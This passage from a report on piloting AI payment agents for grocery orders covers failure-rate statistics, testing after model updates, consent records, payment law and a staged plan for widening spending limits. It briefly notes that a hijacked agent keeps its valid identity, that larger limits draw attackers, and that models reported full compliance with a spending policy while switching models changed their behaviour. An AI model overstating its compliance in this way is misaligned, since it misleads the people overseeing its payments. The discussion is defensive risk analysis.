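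| Correlation within a household | Bound after 3 months (6,000 payments) | Bound after 15 months (30,000 payments) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| 0.1 | 0.10% | 0.07% |
| 0.5 | 0.32% | 0.30% |
| 1 | 0.60% | 0.60% |

Running the pilot for another year helps a lot if payments are independent, but hardly at all if they are strongly correlated. With strong correlation, the company would need more households instead, about 3,000 in total to show that fewer than 1 in 1,000 would have a failure. Correlation is also why Uchibeke counted attack sessions rather than individual runs.

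A pilot without failures can't show how correlated failures are, because there are none to compare. Garcia, Gregorich and colleagues (2017) therefore reported a range of upper bounds in *Absence of Fluoride Varnish–Related Adverse Events in Caries Prevention Trials*. In three trials, 2,424 children received 10,249 dental treatments, and the researchers found no harm. Their upper bound on the rate of harm per treatment was 0.035% with no correlation between treatments of the same child, 0.092% with a correlation of 0.5 and 0.148% with full correlation. The lowest bound is 3 divided by 8,548, the number of treatments after which staff reached a parent. Those running a payment pilot could likewise report a bound for each assumed correlation and count only the payments that somebody checked.

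### Faults that affect every household at once

Some faults, such as a bad update, could affect all 500 agents on the same day. The risk of such a fault has to be estimated by counting days rather than payments. The pilot has run for about 90 days without one, which gives an upper bound of 3.3% a day. This record is compatible with a pilot-wide fault about once a month.

The average loss per payment can hide this risk. One agent might waste $5 once in every 100 payments, while another makes no errors except for a shared fault that costs $50,000 once in every million payments. Both lose an average of five cents per payment. A pilot of 6,000 payments would see about 60 of the small losses but would have only a 0.6% chance of seeing the large one, so the company can't rely on a clean record to rule out the $50,000 loss. A $10,000 daily cap on the whole pilot would limit that loss even if no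 one had seen the fault before.

Rare failures also become more likely to appear as a service grows. Jones, Tong and colleagues tried to predict them from small tests in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025). They estimated how likely each request was to produce a bad answer, even if it usually produced a good one, and extrapolated from the riskiest requests. When they used 900 requests to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. A company could similarly run each grocery request hundreds of times in its test environment and study those that fail most often. But the forecasts were about text rather than purchases, and they assumed that later requests would resemble the tested ones.

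### Checking the results every month

A company can check a clean record as often as it likes, as long as it counts from the first payment and gives up the claim at the first failure. Problems arise if it continues after a failure and decides when to stop by looking at the results. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026), a paper on monitoring risk decisions, explains that ordinary confidence intervals are valid only for a sample size chosen in advance.

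Suppose the company requires 3,000 clean payments in a row and restarts the count after each failure. An agent that fails on average once in every 1,000 payments has a 5% chance of passing on the first attempt. If the company keeps going for 15 months, the agent has about an 80% chance of completing a clean run of 3,000 at some point, even if it never improves. Restarting is reasonable after engineers have repaired the cause of the failure, but the company should still report how many times it restarted.

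The usual remedy is to divide the 5% allowance for error among the checks. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) gives a schedule of shrinking shares that never add up to more than the total allowance, however long the monitoring lasts. For three planned monthly checks, the company can divide the allowance equally, with 1.67% for each. If one of the 6,000 payments has failed by the end, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.10%, compared with 0.08% if the company had planned to look only once.

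Engineers can often fix a fault once they have seen it, so the company may care more about the chance that the next payment will reveal a new kind of fault. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) develops an upper bound on that chance that stays valid however often someone checks it. The paper tests the bound on records of coding agents, whose failures it sorts into 538 categories. Bringing the bound below 10% took 3,045 sessions on average. A grocery agent should have fewer ways to fail, but a few hundred orders are probably too few to reveal nearly every kind of fault.

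Li and colleagues also tried using a cheaper, less accurate reviewer for most sessions. One version cut the sessions that needed a fully reliable check from 3,045 to 896, but the agents had to complete 8,943 sessions before the bound fell below 10%. In a live pilot, the extra sessions would be real purchases, which could cost more than the cheaper reviewer saved.

### Other vendors, amounts, users and attackers

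When the company widens a limit, some of its evidence still applies and some doesn't.

| Change | What the company can reuse | What it must test again |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A second grocer | Results for amount limits and for stopping the agents | Product data, the vendor's name in card requests, refunds, the agent's choice between shops |
| A $400 limit per payment | Evidence that the check enforces the amount it is given | Large orders, the issuer's fraud filters, refunds of large sums |
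| Less careful users | Results for vendor and amount checks | Vague requests, missed errors on confirmation screens, late complaints |
| Attackers drawn by larger sums | The allowlist and the attacks already tried | New attacks and every way of paying that avoids the check |
| A new model version | Results for rules outside the model, and for refunds | The agent's choices and its response to attacks |

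Payments of a kind the pilot didn't test can account for most of the later failures. If a fifth of future payments will go to a grocer that no agent has used, the pilot's statistics put no upper limit on how many of those will fail. Experience with the pilot's grocer is a sensible reason to expect that most will succeed, but that expectation depends on a judgement about how similar the two shops are.

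The company can sometimes correct for differences between the mix of users in the pilot and the mix later on. Li and colleagues point out that early testers may give a product different tasks than later users do. If households with large baskets make up 10% of the pilot and 40% of later customers, any failures among them should count four times as much. This works only if the company knows both shares, and it provides no evidence about kinds of orders that the pilot excluded.

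The bound is also much weaker for small groups of users. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a paper on drug safety, notes that the 3/*n* rule also applies to subgroups of a trial. If 50 of the 500 users are over 75, they account for about 600 payments. If none of those payments fails, the upper bound on the group's failure rate is 0.5%, even if payments are independent.

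Deliberate attacks need to be counted separately from other requests that break a limit. In the example month, the agent made 30 payment requests that broke a limit. That rate would give about 90 in three months, and refusing all of them would show only that the controls miss fewer than 3.3% of such requests. Few of the 90, if any, would be deliberate attacks, because a thief has little to gain from an agent that can spend $50 at one grocer. An agent with a $5,000 limit and a choice of shops is a more attractive target. Waiting for attacks on the smaller pilot won't show how the wider version would respond, so the company has to pay people to attack that version in a test environment.

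### A new model version

A model update can change the agent's decisions even if the company keeps the same instructions and spending rules. Kang and Hsu (2026), in *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, ran 5,760 compliance tests in 12 regulated fields, using three models with the same stored rules and memory. Some but not all switches between models changed the agent's behaviour significantly. Every model reported full compliance with the policy, so asking the new agent whether it understands the $50 limit is not a useful test.

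The model can also change without the company's knowledge. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) describes an experiment that gave opposite results in May and June 2026, although the researchers had requested the same dated version of GPT-4o both times. They concluded that the provider had probably updated the model without announcing it. This is only one case, with eight runs in each month, but it is a good reason to repeat a few fixed tests regularly, even when the provider has not announced an update.

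Published advice on updates mostly comes from researchers, and the proposals differ in how strict they are:

- *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (2026), written for industrial systems, recommends fixing the model version, logging it with every decision and replaying recorded faults after each update. A separate rule-based check decides whether the new version passes.
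- *AI Assurance* (2026) would treat a change of model as a new product release and test each step that uses the model again.
- *Recursive Governance* (2026) would suspend the agent as soon as the provider changes the model, and allow no exceptions for the two highest-risk groups of agents.
- *RADE* (2026) recommends testing every update on a permanent set of old cases and a fresh set that differs from them.

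*RADE* also suggests measuring how often the old and new versions choose different types of outcome, such as buying, asking or refusing, for the same request. This measure alone would miss the almond milk error, because both outcomes count as "buy" if the old version bought oat milk and the new one buys almond milk. The company therefore has to compare the baskets too.

OpenAI tested a larger form of replay on its own products. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real conversations with an earlier model, had a new model write the next reply, and used the results to predict how often it would misbehave after release. When the rate of a type of misbehaviour changed by at least half, the method predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. But for GPT-5.4, the forecasts were no better on average than assuming every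 rate would stay the same. The worst forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations for a fault that occurred 35.2 times per 100,000.

The grocery company could replay its logged requests through a new model without giving it a payment credential. The replay would show which baskets change, and it could cover thousands of orders in a day. It would be less reliable once the new model makes a different choice from the original, because the log doesn't contain the grocer's response to an order that nobody placed. Williams and colleagues faced a similar problem with agents that use tools, and had another AI model imitate the tools' responses. When that model had access to the original records and files, an AI judge could not reliably tell its responses from real ones. For a payment agent, an invented reply that an order succeeded could still hide a duplicate payment.

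### Errors that an approval step removes

An approval step makes the record of completed payments look better than the agent's own performance. Suppose the agent prepares 2,000 orders in a month and households must confirm each one. They reject 60, of which 50 contain an error by the agent and ten are orders the household no longer wants. Of the 1,940 orders they confirm, ten turn out to be wrong.

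The error rate is 0.5% among completed payments (10 in 1,940), but the agent's own error rate is 3% (60 in 2,000). If the company removed the confirmation screen because of the lower figure, it could expect about 60 wrong payments a month instead of 10.

Recording rejected orders and the reasons for them corrects most, but not all, of this bias. Households may miss errors at the confirmation screen and never complain. They may also correct a basket without rejecting it, so the company has to keep the agent's original version and count the correction as an error. People may give vaguer instructions when they know they will see the order before paying, so the agent's error rate could change once the screen is removed.

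A controlled comparison would give a clearer answer. In the PayBench proposal on Manifund, Plunkett plans to run the same scenarios and models under six sets of controls, one of which includes human approval. In a live pilot, the company could remove the approval step for a random tenth of low-value orders and compare their error rate with that of the other low-value orders.

The authorisation check hides errors too, such as the 30 blocked requests in the example month. These errors become important if the company plans to loosen the rule that blocked them.

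### What a short pilot can establish

Even with these bounds, a small pilot is useful because the most common faults appear quickly. A fault that affects 1 payment in 100 has a 95% chance of appearing within 299 independent payments, which takes the grocery pilot less than five days. Carter and Woolson give an example with an even smaller sample. A cancer drug permanently damages the hearing of up to 31% of patients, and a second treatment is meant to prevent this. If seven patients receive both and none loses any hearing, researchers can be 90% confident that the rate is now below 31%, which is enough to justify a larger trial but not to call the treatment safe.

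The company can also test its ability to recover from a failure without waiting for a rare one to happen. It can order goods just to return them, or rehearse an emergency stop. Ten successful rehearsals wouldn't prove that the procedure is reliable, since they would leave an upper bound of 26% on the chance that the next one fails. But many serious problems would show up in the first rehearsal.

For small payments, the company may not need a tighter bound. If payments are independent, 2,000 payments a month with a failure rate of 0.05% would include about one unpermitted payment. If the issuer also enforces a $50 limit per payment, the gross loss would average at most $50 a month. With a $5,000 limit, it could average up to $5,000 a month.

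## Which practices should be settled before the limits are widened?

Before a company widens a pilot's limits, it should be able to identify its agent to the vendor and the issuer, prove what each user agreed to, tell users what the agent has done, cut off the agent's access, refund users for the agent's errors, and say who pays for each kind of loss. It can test each with a drill. Deciding who pays is the hardest, because payment law in the UK, the EU and the US protects people against payments they did not authorise but helps them much less when an agent with permission to pay buys the wrong thing.

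### Identifying the agent

A grocer that can't tell the company's agent from any other bot may refuse its orders or accept an impostor's. According to Freshfields, the UK has no definition of an AI agent's identity, no duty to verify agents and no registry of the companies that operate them.

According to Clifford Chance's notes, participants in a June 2026 roundtable discussed remedies under the name "Know Your Agent". In one proposal, the user signs a digital credential, which the agent presents when it pays. This ties the payment to a person, so the agent needs no legal identity of its own. Some participants worried that competing schemes would leave vendors with several incompatible ways to check an agent. A pilot with one grocer can use a simpler method, a list of trusted agents that the grocer maintains by hand. Under AP2, companies are expected to begin with such lists, and this grocer's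 list would have one entry.

The company can rehearse identification by sending the grocer three small orders: one from its registered agent, one from an unregistered copy, and one from an agent whose registration it has just withdrawn. The drill succeeds if the grocer and the issuer accept only the first order and both record the same agent and household for it. The drill does not test whether the agent follows its instructions, since a hijacked agent keeps its valid identity.

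The company should also place some ordinary orders at odd hours, because roundtable participants saw no satisfactory way yet to stop fraud filters from flagging legitimate agents.

### Recording consent for a dispute

The bank or card network that decides a dispute did not see the household set its limits, but under AP2 the merchant can send it the signed mandate, the basket and the key needed to check the signatures. AP2's first version describes two cases in which an agent picks blue shoes instead of red. If the user approved the basket, the signed record shows the blue shoes, which makes a refund harder to claim. If the agent bought the shoes without that approval, comparing the basket with the user's signed instructions reveals the mistake. These cases are a guide, because each payment network sets its own liability rules.

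A later version of AP2 also lets a merchant require the user to come back and confirm if the merchant is unsure what the user wants. If the usual milk has sold out, the grocer could ask the household to choose between two others, and the answer would become part of the record.

A signature is weak evidence of consent if the user misunderstood the limits. Some roundtable participants expected this to get worse as people set up agents through open-ended conversation. The drill therefore needs two parts:

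- Someone who did not build the system receives the records of 20 orders, some of which broke a limit, and decides which ones the household authorised. Success means the right answer every time, from the records alone.
- Twenty households explain in their own words what the agent may do. If five of them think $150 is the limit for one payment, the company should rewrite the consent screen before it relies on anyone's signature.

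### Notices, revocation and refunds

The roundtable largely dismissed disclosure as a way to protect consumers, partly because people don't read or understand it. Notices after a payment could have the same problem, so the company should measure whether anyone acts on them. If 50 households agree to the test, it could place one unrequested order for each at some point in the month, at its own expense. If 45 households report the order before delivery, the notices work for most people, but if only ten do, the company can't count on households to catch the agent's errors.

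Revocation has to work for a single household as well as for the whole pilot. In the drill, a household withdraws permission while an order is in progress. The drill succeeds if the token, the mandate and any recurring charge all stop working, and the household learns whether the order will still arrive. Davidovic and Tourpe warn that attackers can use a badly designed "kill switch" to shut down a legitimate service. They recommend spreading the controls across the payment system, with graduated responses and clear authority to use them. A second drill should therefore check that a stranger cannot switch off a household's agent.

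In the refund drill, the company returns test orders. The drill succeeds if the money reaches the household by a stated deadline and the software restores the household's monthly allowance at the same time. The test orders should include goods the grocer normally refuses to take back, such as fresh fish, because returning only tinned food would not show what happens with them.

### Unauthorised payments and wrong purchases

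The first question in UK law is whether the household consented to the payment, because *The Payment Services Regulations 2017* (2017) treats a payment as authorised only if the payer consented to it. Regulation 76, *Payment service provider's liability for unauthorised payment transactions*, requires the provider to refund an unauthorised payment and, where applicable, restore the account. According to the text that Better Regulation reproduces, the provider must do so by the end of the next business day after it learns of the payment, unless it has reasonable grounds to suspect fraud.

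This test does not match the distinction between unpermitted payments and permitted but wrong ones. The table shows how it would probably apply to the grocery pilot.

| Event | Breaks the pilot's limits? | Unauthorised in law? | Where the household would probably go first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A thief takes over the account and orders from the grocer | No | Yes | The issuer |
| The agent pays an electronics shop | Yes | Probably, if the household consented only to the grocer | The issuer |
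| The agent orders almond milk instead of oat | No | Probably not | The company |
| The grocer never delivers | No | No | The grocer |

The household with the almond milk agreed to let the agent pay the grocer, and the grocer delivered what the agent ordered, so the next-day refund for unauthorised payments probably would not apply. The household may still have a claim against the company under its contract or consumer law. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority confirmed in March 2026 that existing consumer law applies to transactions by AI agents, according to The Payments Association's *Agentic commerce in UK retail*.

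Lawyers disagree about how well the UK rules fit agents. Roundtable participants considered liability relatively clear when a consumer has set limits in advance. They reasoned that the agent's operator must be a regulated firm or work through one, because starting a payment is a regulated activity, although choosing a product normally is not. On this analysis, no new liability regime would be needed. Their argument relies on the rules for payment initiation firms, which Addleshaw Goddard likewise says would remain responsible for what their systems do. These firms handle bank transfers, so a pilot that uses card payments may need a different analysis.

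Malcolm Dowden of Pinsent Masons sees the main difficulty as deciding when an agent has exceeded the payer's authority, whether by hallucinating or by pursuing its goal too far. In February 2026, Solicitors Journal's *Agentic AI and the rewiring of payment regulation* found no specific guidance on agents that order too much, pay the wrong merchant or misread instructions.

These views are easier to reconcile if the answer depends on how broad the mandate is. An instruction like "Pay this grocer up to $50" leaves little to argue about. Ashfords' *When an AI agent makes the wrong payment, who carries the loss?* gives the example of an agent told to move spare cash to the best available account. The household and the bank could easily disagree about what "best" allowed. A narrow pilot therefore operates where the law is clearest, and liability is likely to become harder to determine each time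 the limits are widened.

The UK rules may also change while a pilot is running. In *Modernising payment services regulation*, a consultation that closed on 6 October 2026, HM Treasury asked whether the rules on consent, authentication and unauthorised payments need updating for agents. According to A&O Shearman's *Modernising UK Payments* (2026), the government has already decided to revoke the statutory requirement for Strong Customer Authentication so that the FCA can write more flexible rules.

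The EU's current directive, PSD2, also treats a payment as authorised only if the payer has consented to it. Ashurst points out that the directive doesn't prescribe how the payer must consent. It is also unclear whether the operator of an agent that starts bank payments needs its own regulatory authorisation. The EU has agreed to replace PSD2 with a new directive and a regulation. In *UK Payment Services Regulation* (2026), BCLP expects the UK and EU regimes to diverge, so a company should not assume that terms written for one will work in the other.

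In the US, the rules depend on the type of payment. For debit cards and bank transfers, Regulation E (12 CFR 1005.2(m)) defines an unauthorised transfer as one started by someone other than the consumer, without actual authority and with no benefit to the consumer. The definition excludes transfers by anyone the consumer gave the card or login to, until the consumer tells the bank that this person no longer has authority. If a court treated the agent's operator as such a person, the household could be liable for the agent's mistakes until it notified the bank. A US revocation drill should therefore check that the notice reaches the bank as well as the company.

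For credit cards, Regulation Z caps a consumer's liability for unauthorised use at $50 and allows disputes over goods the seller did not deliver as agreed. The almond milk would be hard to dispute on that ground. Both regulations predate AI agents, so it is uncertain how they apply to an agent's errors.

These protections are mainly for consumers. In the UK, a larger business can agree with its provider to drop some of them, and roundtable participants expected contracts to settle most liability between companies.

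### Naming who pays

Where the law is uncertain, the company can still promise its users more than the law requires. Addleshaw Goddard warns that consumers may not know whether a firm, a model provider, a platform or their own agent is responsible for an error. The household should have one place to complain, and the companies can divide the bill afterwards. The grocery company could propose these terms:

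| Loss | Who refunds the household | Who bears the cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Payment to a vendor outside the allowlist | The issuer | The company, if its checks failed |
| Wrong product or quantity, chosen by the agent | The company | The company |
| Wrong product that the household approved on screen | The company | The company |
| Missing or damaged goods | The grocer | The grocer |
| Purchase the household made and later denies | Nobody, if the records prove it | The household |

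The third row may go beyond what the law requires of the company. With a $50 limit, refunding these errors costs little and gives households a reason to report them. At higher amounts, the company might want insurance, which the roundtable also discussed.

In the drill, staff at the company, the grocer and the issuer each receive five invented complaints, one for each row, and decide separately who pays. The terms are clear enough to use if all three give the same answers. If the grocer and the company each name the other, they have found a gap in the terms before it affects a customer.

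### A widening plan for the grocery pilot

The plan below is an illustration with invented figures. Published guidance supports the type of precaution at each step but not the amounts. The pilot starts with 500 households, one grocer, and limits of $50 per payment, $150 per household per month and $10,000 per day overall. Each step changes one dimension and keeps the earlier changes.

| Change | Entry condition | New exposure cap | Go back if |
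| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. From 500 to 1,000 households | All the drills have succeeded; three months without an unpermitted payment | $20,000 a day for the whole pilot | Refunds take more than two working days on average |
| 2. A second grocer | Identification and refund drills succeed there; a month of shadow running | $4,000 a day at the new grocer, within the $20,000 | Three households in a week pay both grocers for the same shop |
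| 3. Payments up to $100, with confirmation above $50 | Both grocers can cancel and refund a $100 order | $10,000 a day in payments above $50, within the $20,000 | Households reject or correct more than 5% of the large orders |
| 4. No confirmation between $50 and $100 | Errors in fewer than 2% of 500 large orders, judged as the agent first prepared them | $5,000 a day in these payments, within the $20,000 | Reviewers find three wrong orders in a weekly sample of 50 |
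| 5. One $12 monthly delivery plan per household | Twenty households cancel a test plan, and none pays again | $12,000 a month in plan fees, in addition to the daily cap | Any household pays after cancelling |

The cap in step 4 is half the cap in step 3 because nobody checks these orders before the agent pays. If every household placed one $100 order a month, large orders would average about $3,300 a day, so the lower cap still leaves room for a busy Saturday.

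The plan raises the payment limit before it removes the confirmation screen, so the company can see how the agent handles larger baskets while households can still stop a purchase. Davidovic and Tourpe think high-risk or high-value payments should need human approval, which supports this order. They also recommend supervised testing before full deployment, which applies to step 1, and monitoring with automatic alerts, which the company would need from step 4 onwards. The delivery plan in step 5 follows their description of limited-scope permissions that the user can revoke.

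Singapore's framework for agentic AI contains similar advice, according to Davidovic and Tourpe's summary. Under the framework, organisations should assess risks and choose suitable uses beforehand, limit an agent's autonomy and its access to tools and data, set checkpoints that require a person's approval, apply technical controls throughout the agent's life, and inform and educate users. Steps 3 and 4 correspond to the approval checkpoints, and the entry conditions throughout serve as the risk assessment.

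Adding the second grocer may be a bigger change than it looks. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, argues that each organisational boundary an agent crosses changes what is needed to govern it. A company can correct any agent it runs, but it can't alter another organisation's systems and has to rely on agreed rules. If the second grocer uses its own AI agent to offer substitutes, the two agents could settle on a basket that neither company would have chosen. The contract should therefore specify which offers the grocer's agent may make, and the shadow running should include those offers.

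Going back after a widening means restoring the previous limits, not closing the pilot. If households start paying both grocers, the company removes the second grocer and continues the pilot with the same 1,000 households.

### How much authority people will give agents

Research in *The Mills Review*, a study of AI in retail financial services for the FCA, found that one in five UK adults was open to AI making decisions for them, according to GoCardless' *The government has a clear action plan for agentic commerce* (2026). About a quarter trusted general-purpose AI tools for financial advice, often without realising that the usual complaint routes would not apply, according to GoCardless' *AI Adoption Plan* (2026). GoCardless, which sells payment services for agents to use, gives no sample size for either figure. The first figure covers decisions in general, so it doesn't show how many people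 would let an agent pay.

Demand was strongest for help with complex or high-stakes choices, which makes a grocery pilot a poor test of that demand. People may most want help with the decisions that a cautious company would hand over to agents last. GoCardless expects consumers to delegate recurring bills before one-off purchases because they already do something similar with direct debits. That is plausible, but GoCardless has a commercial interest in that outcome because recurring bills are its main business.

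Financial firms are using agents cautiously. The Bank of England and the FCA surveyed 196 firms in 2026, of which 105 answered the full survey. Legal 500 reports that 80% of those 105 had deployed agents, mostly to support decisions that people make and carry out. The results apply only to the participating firms, and they don't show how much authority a shop would accept from a customer's agent.

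The evidence on merchants is opinion rather than survey data. Some roundtable participants expected merchants, not consumers, to decide which agents may buy from them. They also thought merchants would pay for any payment method that increased sales. This suggests that merchants will accept agents that bring in customers and block those that cause disputes.

A household's confidence in an agent is a poor basis for widening limits, because it can come after ten good orders, which is far too few to reveal a rare fault. Mastercard's Pablo Fourez expects consumers to give agents more authority after repeated successful purchases, according to PYMNTS's *Mastercard Bets Shoppers Will Trust AI Agents One Purchase at a Time* (2026), and people may behave this way. The company should let households choose tighter limits than the plan allows, but not looser ones. *The Mills Review* expresses doubt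 that full autonomy would suit current UK regulation or public attitudes.

### Objections to narrow pilots

Closed pilots could divide the market. AP2 argues that without a common protocol, companies will build incompatible systems. Users' agents would then work at only some shops, small merchants would struggle to pay for several integrations, and payment companies could not compare signs of fraud across all agents. This argument favors AP2, which offers the common protocol, but comments at the roundtable partly supported it. Participants thought closed systems were winning commercially for now, and recalled that fragmented standards had helped to stall open banking.

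A short pilot with one grocer does little harm of this kind if the company can add a second without rebuilding its software. The danger comes later, when the first grocer has a year's head start and perhaps a contract that excludes its rivals. The company should avoid exclusive terms, publish what a vendor must do to join, and disclose any commission it receives. If adding a second grocer in step 2 takes six months of custom work, the objection was right.

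The narrow agent may also not be useful enough to attract anyone. Roundtable participants doubted that enough consumers wanted these tools or would pay for them, and noted that an agent is worth running only if its value exceeds its operating cost. They feared that pre-set instructions would make agents safe but not very helpful. The one-item limit in Instant Checkout supports this concern. A pilot can at least measure the problem by asking households that leave whether they disliked the agent itself or its limits.

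The company should not pay people to use the agent while it measures demand. Roundtable participants heard that x402, a protocol for payments by software, had reportedly handled more than 150 million transactions before volumes fell. The fall led them to ask whether incentives had inflated the early numbers. Free delivery for the pilot's households could inflate the company's measure of demand.

Commercial pressure may also determine when the limits change. Davidovic and Tourpe report that Instant Checkout charged a 4% transaction fee. At that rate, the 500 households would bring in at most $3,000 a month, and doubling their monthly limit would double that maximum. The product team would have a reason to read ambiguous results generously. Somebody whose pay doesn't depend on sales should approve each change, and the company should write down the conditions for widening the limits before it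 sees the results.

The opposite failure is a pilot that never ends. A company can use the "pilot" label to excuse weak customer support for years, while users carry risks they accepted for a short trial. Each stage should have an end date on which the company widens the limits, returns to the previous stage or closes the service. The company may reasonably decide that an agent with a $50 limit at one grocer is all its customers need. It should then stop calling the service a pilot and offer ordinary customer terms, including a permanent promise to refund the agent's mistakes.
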